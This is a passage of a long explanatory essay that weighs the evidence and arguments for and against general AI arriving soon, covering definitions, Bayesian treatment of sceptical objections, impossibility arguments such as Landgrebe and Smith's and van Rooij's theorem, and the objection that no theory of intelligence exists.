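# Is there evidence that general AI is near? The case for dismissing the claim, and how it has held up

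## What is claimed, what is denied, and how evidence bears on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Researchers have been trying to build one since the 1950s, and some have said for nearly as long that success was close. Critics have answered that nothing supports such claims, because no general system works, nobody has a theory of how one could, and earlier predictions failed. Large language models (LLMs) have made the argument more urgent. They learn to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text, and the best of them now converse, write software and prove mathematical theorems. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that AGI might have arrived or become imminent when it released its model Astra in September 2026.

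### Definitions of AGI

The meaning of "AGI" has changed since the 1990s, when interest in AI was low and a small group of researchers used the term to urge the field to aim at thinking machines again. Many people now use it for superhuman intelligence, or even for consciousness. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, separates how many kinds of task a system can handle from how well it handles them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, while the first LLMs could handle many kinds of task but were barely articulate. By that standard, AGI arrived some years ago, as he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks today's machines still fall short because a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less reading. Bach and Agüera y Arcas could agree on every fact about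 what current models do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, list eight definitions in current use. Five of them give an idea of the spread:

| Definition | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Economic task completion | Perform most economically valuable work at or above human level |
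| High-level machine intelligence | Carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills |
| Cognitive equivalence | Match a well-educated adult across the core domains of human cognition |
| Transformative AI | Cause a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger |

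Even a single term can refer to two thresholds. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that machines could do most professions in one well-known survey of experts, and every task in later ones. Forecast dates depend heavily on which threshold is used. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast from AI researchers was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

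Forecasts may also concern different stages of the same technology. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, then spreads into products and workplaces, and later changes productivity or employment enough for economists to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

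### Possibility, method and date

Someone who says that AGI is near usually claims that it is possible, that a particular method will reach it, and that it will arrive by a certain date. If AGI arrives by 2035, that will prove it is possible, but it may have come from a method that few people now favour. Or LLMs might lead to AGI, but not until 2070.

Evidence for one of these claims may have little bearing on the others. The human brain is strong evidence that a physical system can have general intelligence, but it gives almost no information about whether or when LLMs will achieve it. If LLMs kept failing at some kind of reasoning however large they became, that would be evidence against the method. It would count against an early date only to the extent that no other method was close behind, and it would not affect whether AGI is possible.

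Critics conflate the claims as readily as advocates do. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) discusses superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person and so a higher bar than AGI. He writes that "we have no idea how to create such machines", that nobody knows whether they are possible, and that if they are, many key innovations are still needed. He presents all this as a single point. But doubting that such machines are possible requires an argument from physics or the theory of computation, denying that larger LLMs will suffice requires evidence about LLMs, and saying that many innovations are still needed is a forecast.

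Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, separates the question of whether current methods can produce human-level AI from the question of when it will arrive. He holds that current LLMs cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and the ability to plan. Yet in 2024, as Sarma and colleagues note, he said that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and might take much longer.

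In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) disputes the inference that AGI must be far off if LLMs cannot reach it. He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new approach, and asks how new it would have to be. His list of landmarks includes the transformer (the network design behind LLMs) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. If AGI needs only another advance of that size, it could come soon. But the list has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early neural network, and modern deep learning in 2010. A critic who thinks the fault in LLMs lies in their foundations can point to that 43-year gap. Alexander's argument shows that the inference does not hold in general, but leaves open how deep the fault in LLMs goes, if there is one.

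Forecasts differ widely. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as expecting the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. At the later end of the range, it gives 2045 as the median forecast of Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, for the full automation of remote work. Anthropic's statement is an imminence claim, meaning one that puts AGI or something close to it within a short stated period. Erdil's date is too distant to qualify, although he also expects machines to take over a very large share of intellectual work within a working lifetime.

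### Four common dismissals

The simplest objection to the claim that general AI is near is that no general system exists. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives at least a 1 percent chance of superintelligence within five years. A reader replied that there is "little to no evidence" for such technology in the near future, because current LLMs lack properties that AGI would need, such as planning.

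Newport's remark that nobody has any idea how to build such machines is a short version of the objection from theory. The full objection is that nobody can say what general intelligence consists of or derive a design for it from first principles, so nobody can tell whether a given program is a step towards it.

Other critics point to the record of past predictions. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), an article by the science writer Philip Ball, says that most predictions by people who work in AI "have been wrong", and that a job in the industry makes a commentator less reliable. Ball is disputing the warning that AI may kill everyone, but the same argument can be used against predictions of when general AI will arrive. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky describes sometimes hearing that his estimates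 were probably wrong because past ones had been.

The last of the four concerns is about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Below Newport's essay, one reader wrote that the best models had gone from about 2 percent to complete success during 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of reasoning without language. Another reader replied that benchmarks are "knowledge checks rather than reads on raw intelligence". Sarma and colleagues describe the concern more precisely as one of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A model that scores 95 percent on a reasoning test may have learned to recognise the test's format.

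Some critics cite the lack of a working system or of a theory as evidence against AGI being near. Others cite failed forecasts or misleading scores to undermine the evidence that it is near, and if they succeed, the listener is left with whatever he or she had reason to believe before hearing that evidence.

### Prior probability and the likelihood ratio

A prior probability is the probability a person gives to a claim before taking a particular observation into account. The likelihood ratio measures what the observation adds: it is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief, combines the two:

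odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the claim, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves the probability unchanged, however striking the observation.

Take a method with a 10 percent prior of reaching AGI within ten years, and the observation that no general system exists today. If the method is going to fail, the observation is certain, so its probability is 1. If the method is going to succeed, the observation is still very likely, because most methods that need up to ten more years would have no general system to show at this stage. Call that probability 0.9. The revised probability is

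(0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.09 / 0.99 ≈ 9 percent.

The lack of a working system is therefore evidence against the claim, but it lowers the estimate by only about one percentage point. Someone who thinks 0.9 is too high and uses 0.7 instead still gets about 7 percent.

Suppose the claim is instead that AGI will arrive within the next few months, and the prior is still 10 percent. If that were true, developers would very probably have a general system running in some form already, so the chance of seeing none might be only 0.2. The probability of the claim then falls to 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2 percent. The objection that nothing works yet is therefore strong against a claim about the next few months, though very weak against a claim about the next decade.

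Evidence in favour works the same way. Suppose rising benchmark scores are three times as probable if the method will succeed as if it will fail, so that they raise the estimate from 10 to 25 percent. A critic then shows that developers tuned their models to the tests, and that scores would have risen just as much either way. The ratio drops to 1 and the estimate returns to 10 percent, but no lower. A record of failed forecasts can affect testimony similarly. If enthusiasts announce AGI in every decade whatever the state of the field, their latest announcement has a ratio of 1 and gives a listener no reason to change the estimate. It would count against AGI being near only if enthusiasts were more inclined to make such announcements when AGI was far away.

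A claim can be unsupported without having been shown to be false. It is unsupported when nobody has produced an observation much more probable if it is true than if it is false, and its probability is then the prior, which can be tiny or substantial. Showing it to be false takes an observation that would be nearly impossible if it were true, such as the stated date passing without AGI. The four dismissals fall far short of that against a ten-year claim. Even on the generous assumption that each is independent evidence against it with a likelihood ratio of 0.9, together they would lower a probability of 10 percent to about 7. They are also not independent, since the lack of a theory may be part of the reason nobody has built a working system.

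### The burden of proof

All of this depends on the prior, and many sceptics would say that 10 percent is far too high. The philosopher Dan Williams made that case in November 2026 in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), which defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". He doubts the strong view that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that the result will quickly surpass the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task, and that the world will change radically very soon afterwards. A responsible sceptic in his sense accepts that AI is improving fast, and does not call LLMs fancy auto-complete, confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities rest on something no machine could reproduce. The first ground for doubt that remains is that "crazy things rarely happen" and extraordinary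 claims require extraordinary evidence.

In the terms of the previous section, an extraordinary claim has a low prior and extraordinary evidence has a large likelihood ratio. A claim with a prior of 10 percent needs a ratio of 9 to become as likely as not, and one with a prior of one in a thousand needs a ratio of 999. The maxim is therefore sound, but it does not refute anything. Williams concedes that none of the reasons for scepticism he knows of is conclusive, so sceptics must allow that the other side may be right. He thinks their arguments show, at most, that the other side is wrong about speed and scale. The amount of evidence needed also depends on the claim. Williams is discussing perhaps a century of technological progress within a decade, which is much more extraordinary than a system that does most intellectual work, and some people who expect such a system do not expect such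 rapid progress.

How low the prior should be depends on what one counts. The forum reader who saw little to no evidence counted all possible decades and concluded that any single one has a chance "way less than 1%". Karnofsky considers a similar count over centuries, in which the prior for any one being the most important in history is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. He objects that the present is not a random draw, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and people have been trying to build AGI only since about 1956. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since a count over all decades gives the 1720s the same chance as the 2020s, even though computers did not exist in the 1720s.

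An alternative is to estimate the chance of AGI from how long people have tried to build it. The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* years of trying without success, the rule gives a chance of *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1) of success in the next *m* years. For AGI in 2021, after 65 years of failure, that comes to 15/81, or about 19 percent, by 2036. The figure is surely too high, because the same rule would have given even odds of success in the very first year. A report that Karnofsky summarises, from the foundation he then helped to run, adapts such methods and gives a best guess of 8 percent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18. It uses only the length and scale of the effort and the fact that it had not yet succeeded. Karnofsky concludes that a few decades of failure do little to rule out success in the next few. He does grant the sceptics that two centuries of steady economic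 growth, at a few percent a year, are a reason to be especially doubtful of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

People who expect AGI soon also reply that a confident denial is itself a forecast. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander agrees with the common remark that every exponential curve eventually flattens, but points out that this doesn't tell us when. He argues that anyone who says AI will level off below some threshold needs either a model of what will stop it or a default expectation. For a process nobody understands, his proposed default is that it will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Counted from 2019, that means roughly another seven years of rapid improvement, with a 22 percent chance that it ends within two. He admits that he doesn't know what the distribution behind the 22 percent figure means in the case of AI. A critic with real knowledge of, say,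 the supply of training data has no reason to adopt a rule meant for total ignorance, but would then be accepting Alexander's demand by offering a model.

Alexander's later essay *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) applies the point to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had doubted at several stages since 2019 that language models would improve much further. Alexander treats each doubt as a failed prediction. He writes that there is "no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", including just short of human ability. But the lack of an argument for a ceiling below human level does not show that there is no such ceiling.

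A more confident denial needs more support. Suppose a critic puts the chance of AGI within the next ten years below one in a thousand. To reach that estimate from 10 percent, someone would need evidence more than a hundred times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. The fact that nothing works yet falls far short of that ratio. The critic can instead defend a much lower starting estimate, but must then explain why the chance was so small to begin with. Pointing out that advocates have not proved their case neither provides the needed evidence nor justifies a lower starting estimate.

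## Arguments that general AI is possible or impossible in principle

### The brain as an existence proof

The usual reason for thinking general AI possible is that people already have general intelligence. The brain is an existence proof, meaning a working instance which shows that a thing is possible. About a kilogram and a half of matter can learn languages, prove theorems and run a business, so some arrangement of matter can have general intelligence. Extending this to computers takes a longer argument:

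1. The brain is a physical system, and its workings produce human intelligence.
2. A computer can simulate any finite physical system to any accuracy.
3. A computer could therefore simulate a brain.
4. A simulated brain would do the same intellectual work as a real one.
5. So a computer can do the intellectual work that people do.

The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle supports step 2. According to the original Church-Turing thesis, from 1936, an idealised computer called a Turing machine can work out anything a person could by following fixed rules with unlimited time and paper. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version, according to which a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He showed that an ordinary Turing machine cannot do this exactly for quantum systems, and described a universal quantum computer for this purpose. An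 ordinary computer can still approximate a quantum system, though perhaps too slowly to be useful.

Dualists reject step 1 because they think the mind is not physical. The mathematician Roger Penrose rejects step 2, using an argument that the philosopher John Lucas first made in 1961. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) counts this argument among the serious challenges to the view that thinking is computation. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas and Penrose say that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so cannot be following such rules. The standard reply is that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and nobody can see that the rules their own brain follows are consistent. As Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model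 Skepticism*, Penrose allows that thinking may be a kind of computation that a Turing machine cannot perform. Even if Penrose is right, then, engineers might build a thinking machine, but it would not be a digital computer.

The philosopher John Searle rejected step 4, arguing that simulated thinking need not be thinking, just as a simulated fire burns nothing down. But a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes the same point about anything that consists of processing information. If AGI means a system that can do most intellectual work, the argument doesn't depend on whether Searle is right about consciousness or understanding.

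Landgrebe and Smith (2026) raise a different objection in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, which restates their book-length case that AGI is mathematically impossible. They are strict materialists and accept that the brain is physical. But they reply that Deutsch's principle is an unproved conjecture, and that it would help only someone who had the right equations and the starting state. For a brain, nobody could measure that state, because it includes roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information. This objection applies only to copying a particular brain particle by particle, however. If some program would behave as a brain does, it exists as a mathematical object even if nobody can find it, so the difficulty is in the search.

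An argument from neural networks has the same gap. Around 1989, George Cybenko and the team of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved the universal approximation theorems. These show that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, staying within any chosen margin of error everywhere in the region. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, from situations to responses, some network produces it almost exactly. Landgrebe and Smith object, correctly, that the theorems do not show that training on finite data would ever find that network. Guerzhoy sorted well-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit they allege, and found that a surprising number are about what training can find. One is LeCun's complaint that LLMs lack a model of the world. A large enough network could contain such a model, so his complaint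 must be that training on text will not produce one.

### What evolution shows about difficulty

Natural selection produced general intelligence without foresight, which might suggest that a design for it is not too hard to find. The philosopher David Chalmers argued from two premises, that evolution produced human intelligence and that if evolution could do it, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before there were aeroplanes.

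Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, identify a flaw in this reasoning. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might take so much luck that only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produces it. Either way, everyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where it evolved. The observation that it evolved here is therefore equally probable on both hypotheses, so it gives no information about how hard intelligence is to evolve. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

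Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right way to count. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were random draws from all the observers who exist, and the ratio is 1 if the relevant observers are evolved intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's own existence favours hypotheses on which there are many observers. Easy evolution would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with people like us, so this assumption multiplies the odds of easy evolution by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom note that the same assumption has consequences many find hard to accept. For example, anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

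Some biological evidence holds even without the self-indication assumption, because the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own line of ancestors, not in separate lines such as the octopus's. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. So the steps from a primitive nervous system to a fairly capable brain cannot have been wildly improbable, unless the shared ancestor already had some rare advantage that is hard to notice. The evidence does not cover human-level ability, which has evolved only once, and octopus brains may work in a way that could never reach it.

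Timing provides further evidence. Suppose a burglar has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. In the successful runs, even a lock that would normally take a million years took a fraction of an hour, about as long as each of the other hard locks. About the same amount of time also remains at the end, so the time left over indicates how many hard locks there were. On Earth, intelligence appeared with perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. In this model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* grows as *t*ⁿ. With seven hard steps, only 21 percent of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. With fifty, only about 1 in 50,000 would have. The model also implies that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

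All this is still compatible with a few very improbable steps. The physicist Brandon Carter, who devised the model, took the timing as a sign that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than its planet lasts. Whether this matters for AI depends on which steps were improbable. If they were the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can ignore them, because building a computer doesn't require building a cell.

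The argument also assumes that if natural selection could produce something without extraordinary luck, engineers can too. They might rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer of the time managed about 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid some of the effort that selection wasted on traits such as resistance to parasites, but the saving might be 5 orders of magnitude or 25. Without such a simulation, the argument depends on a general confidence in human ingenuity, which needs support from outside biology. The evolutionary record therefore makes it less likely that intelligence is hard to produce in several particular ways, but it doesn't show when general AI will arrive. The selection effect doesn't weaken the existence proof,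 since even a freak accident shows that intelligence is possible.

### Non-ergodic systems

Landgrebe and Smith think the search for general AI must fail because no adequate mathematical model exists. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. People and their surroundings are complex systems, which evolve, depend on context and never settle into equilibrium. Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, because the data these systems generate are non-ergodic.

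A process is ergodic with respect to some quantity if the average of that quantity over time, along a single history, equals its average across all possible histories. It is non-ergodic if the two averages differ or if the average over time never settles. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability in every round. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5 percent a round. If everyone starts with $100, the typical player has about 50 cents after 100 rounds, while a few enormous winners raise the average to about $13,000.

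Training a machine learning model reduces its average error on past examples. Statistical theory guarantees a similarly low error on new cases only if they come from the same probability distribution as those examples. Landgrebe and Smith say that the distribution always changes where people are concerned, so good results in training don't guarantee good results in the future. They conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence.

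The gamble is non-ergodic, yet anyone who watched a few hundred rounds could model it completely, because the rule that changes a player's wealth stays the same. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the example is simple and does not generalise to real complex systems. If so, non-ergodicity alone cannot be the obstacle. Their argument also requires that human behaviour contain no stable regularities of the kind intelligence would need, which the definition of non-ergodicity does not establish. Statistical theory does not guarantee that a model will do well on a new distribution, but it may still do so, particularly if it has learned regularities that both distributions share.

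People face the same difficulty. A child hears a finite number of sentences and then holds conversations that nobody has held before. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, writing that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. But on their own materialist view, the brain is a finite physical system with a finite past. If no such system could cope with a changing world, people couldn't either. Landgrebe and Smith must therefore hold that the brain copes by some mechanism that no computer program could match, and the fact that the world changes is no evidence for that.

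They hold it because, they argue, the brain is itself a complex system, too complex to model. In a 2023 reply to the book, Rapaport points out that this could mean either that no known mathematics can fully model such systems or that no mathematics ever could. The conclusion needs the second claim, but the book's evidence is mostly a survey of existing methods, along with the opinions of eminent physicists that no better ones will come. Rapaport contrasts this with the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will ever stop, which Turing proved no general method can solve. The 2026 paper contains no such proof either. Its authors write that they "do not think" the human mind can create the required mathematics.

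Rapaport also asks why a machine would need a complete model. People drive, talk and plan with very partial knowledge of the world, and they make mistakes. An artificial system has to perform within the human range, and it can do that without reproducing a brain. He points out that engineers build steam engines although nobody can model every detail of what happens inside one. Natural selection produced brains without modelling them, so a mind can come into being without anyone first having a theory or model of it. Complexity may well still limit what people can explain. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023), in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, argue that it could prevent anyone from explaining the mind in terms of the brain even if the mind is wholly physical.

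Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines will fail continually renewed tests whose contents are not in their training data. They also criticise existing benchmarks, but accept that flawed benchmarks would not prove AGI impossible.

### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more precise argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that thinking is computation and that a program for human-like behaviour exists, but aim to prove that nobody could find it in practice by learning from data.

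They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any method of machine learning, including those not yet invented. The data are pairs, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a person might do in it. A string of up to *n* binary digits describes each situation. Out of a set *B* of possible behaviours, a smaller set *B*ₛ is human-like in situation *s*. Dr Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit, such that

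probability that *A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the success rate of a random guess. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, it is 5 percent. The extra term ε(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as situations become more complicated, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr Ingenia may fail most of the time, as long as her chance of finding such a program does not shrink faster than that either. Van Rooij and colleagues made the task this easy so that if it is still infeasible, the real task must be harder.

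A task is intractable, roughly, if the time it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem. For a problem of size *n* = 100, *n*³ steps is a million, which a computer does in an instant, while 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰. The proof that Dr Ingenia's task is intractable uses a reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to the task would give a fast solution to a problem already known to be hard, in this case one called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives sample inputs, each paired with a 0 or a 1, and is promised that either some short, efficient program always predicts the digit correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must say which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

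Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could feed it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the inputs as situations and the digits as behaviours. They could run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best one. If a perfect program exists, the method must sometimes find one that clearly beats chance; otherwise, every program will do about as well as a coin toss. This test would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If the usual assumptions of complexity theory hold, that is impossible, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

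Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims that AGI is inevitable are false. They say that any system engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that impressive current systems are "decoys" whose errors will show up under rigorous testing.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof's weak point is what it counts as data. The task is described as learning from human behaviour, but the proof allows data from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. The reduction depends on this because it feeds the learner samples from an arbitrary puzzle. A method that worked well on human behaviour might fail on the puzzle, and then there would be no contradiction. The proof does establish that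 no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, but computer scientists have known results of that kind since the 1980s.

To show that something was wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy applied it to a different task. The mathematics stays the same when "human-like behaviour" is replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

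Neural networks can learn to classify photographs because photographs have structure, and the design of the networks suits that structure. Human behaviour has structure too. For example, chess players mostly make legal moves, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. A repaired proof would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn despite its structure. Guerzhoy considers repairing the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can encrypt messages with a secret key, for instance, but neither a machine nor a person could learn to predict the result from examples that leave out the key, so a machine's failure to do so would show nothing about general intelligence.

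The objection seems decisive against the theorem as a result about human-like AI. It does not show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy says so. Even a repaired theorem could show only so much. Intractability describes how the computation required grows as situations become more complicated without end, whereas people deal with situations of limited complexity. A task may therefore be intractable in this sense and still be feasible at the sizes that matter. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. It describes AI and other advances in computing as having already brought most of the practical benefits that people expected if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem with quickly checkable solutions could also be solved quickly. Computers have become good at many kinds of problems that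 are intractable in the worst case, because the examples that arise in practice are often easier.

In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues from evolution, a physical process that produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings is intractable for any physical process, then either P equals NP, which most experts doubt, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth and the selection effect concealed how unlikely it was. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the mathematical assumption. Someone who believes that the mind is physical can more simply deny that producing such beings was intractable. The argument does not apply to a narrower claim about learning from examples of human behaviour, since evolution had no such examples.

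### What a proof would settle

A proof that AGI is possible would change most forecasts very little. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that AGI is possible and gives it a 10 percent chance of arriving within ten years. The proof would raise that chance to about 10.5 percent. Someone who thought AGI had only a 50 percent chance of being possible would have to double their forecast, but they would learn nothing new about how long AGI would take to build. The proof also would not favour LLMs over any other method.

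A sound proof that no machine could have general intelligence would reduce the probability of general AI to zero, regardless of benchmark trends or expert forecasts. A proof that learning from examples cannot produce general intelligence would rule out only methods that depend on such learning, including the one behind today's language models. Neither proof exists. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone proves it possible.

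## The objection that there is no theory of intelligence

Many critics doubt that engineers can build general AI without a theory of intelligence, at least within a few years, even though natural selection produced brains without one.

### Explanations that nobody has

David Deutsch, the physicist whose principle about simulating physical systems supports the existence proof, is certain that AGI is possible. In *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay available in abridged form from the Oxford Martin School (2012), he nevertheless argues that the field has made no progress in six decades. He thinks the ability to create new explanations sets people apart. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that they do this through conjecture and criticism, which means guessing at an explanation and then looking for its faults. They can use experience to test the guess, but they cannot derive the guess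 from it. A programmer can specify what a chess program must achieve, but Deutsch thinks nobody can specify creativity that way, so programmers first need a philosophical account of how it works.

In the online discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a reader objected at the time that researchers had made important advances, such as networks that represent how uncertain facts depend on one another. Deutsch had already ruled out that kind of reply, because he regards game-playing programs, search engines and chatbots as unrelated to AGI, however well they perform. His claim of no progress is therefore very hard to test, since no performance short of AGI would count against it.

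Deutsch's argument also doesn't imply that AGI is far away. He writes that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information for this ability must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore finds it plausible that "just a single idea" stands between us and the breakthrough, although it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. The inference is shaky, because those differences modify a chimpanzee's brain, which nobody knows how to build either. But if Deutsch is right, someone could find the missing explanation next year or in three centuries.

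In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argues more specifically that AI lacks abduction, which is inference from an observation to a likely explanation. Someone who sees a wet street can infer that it has probably rained, although a burst pipe would also explain it. In deduction, someone who knows that it has rained and that rain wets the street concludes that the street is wet. In induction, someone who has seen a wet street after every shower infers that the next shower will wet it too. The Next Web (2021) quotes Larson as saying that people guess at plausible hypotheses "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities". He thinks current AI relies on induction from large amounts of data. Programmers tried to add abduction in the 1980s and 1990s, but he told the technology site TechTalks, for its article *Abductive inference*, that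 they had only reformulated a kind of deduction.

A review from the Independent Institute reduces the book to the argument that human-level intelligence requires abduction, nobody knows how to program abduction, and therefore computers don't have human-level intelligence. The reviewer doubts the first premise, because researchers do not agree on what abduction is or how people use it. A more serious problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a computer could acquire an ability without anyone knowing how to program it.

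A third complaint is that some people forecast AGI but will not say how anyone would build it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a 2025 interview that AI able to learn as people do was perhaps five to twenty years away. He also said that nobody yet knows how to build such systems. When the interviewer asked what would make a machine learn that way, Sutskever first mentioned the value function, a running estimate of how well a task is going, which lets a learner correct itself before the task is finished. Pressed further, he said that he had many opinions but couldn't discuss them freely, presumably because competitors would benefit.

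Critics reasonably replied that this gives the public nothing to assess. Sutskever would probably have kept quiet about his ideas whether they were excellent or worthless, so his silence is almost no evidence either way. Only his general record as a researcher then supports his forecast.

### Believers who demanded understanding

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI to surpass people and was trying to work out how to make it safe, shared the demand for a theory with people who doubted that AGI was near. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky (2008) attacked researchers who hoped to get intelligence by imitating the look of the brain, calling this "science by voodoo doll". A computer chip adds numbers because its makers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because it resembles an abacus. He challenged builders of neural networks to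 explain, without mentioning the brain, how their algorithm would produce intelligence. He wrote that anyone who couldn't answer would fail to design AI.

*Failure By Analogy* (2008) considers how shocked someone could justifiably be if a prediction failed. An astronomer could be very shocked to find Mercury in the orbit of Mars, but someone who wired up many artificial neurons and saw no intelligence would have no right to be surprised, since earthworms have neurons too.

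He was equally critical of the idea that intelligence would "emerge" from many simple parts. *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) points out that everything larger than a quark arises from the interaction of smaller things, so calling something emergent explains nothing about it. The computer designer Danny Hillis (1988) had reached a similar conclusion. He saw why the idea appealed to builders of thinking machines, but wrote that they could learn nothing from it about how to build one or why it would work.

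Then a method arrived that met almost none of these demands. The engineers who build a large language model do not write grammar or facts into it. They start with a network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. The network predicts the next word of a text, and a program measures the error. For each weight, the program works out the gradient, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

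new weight = old weight − η × gradient

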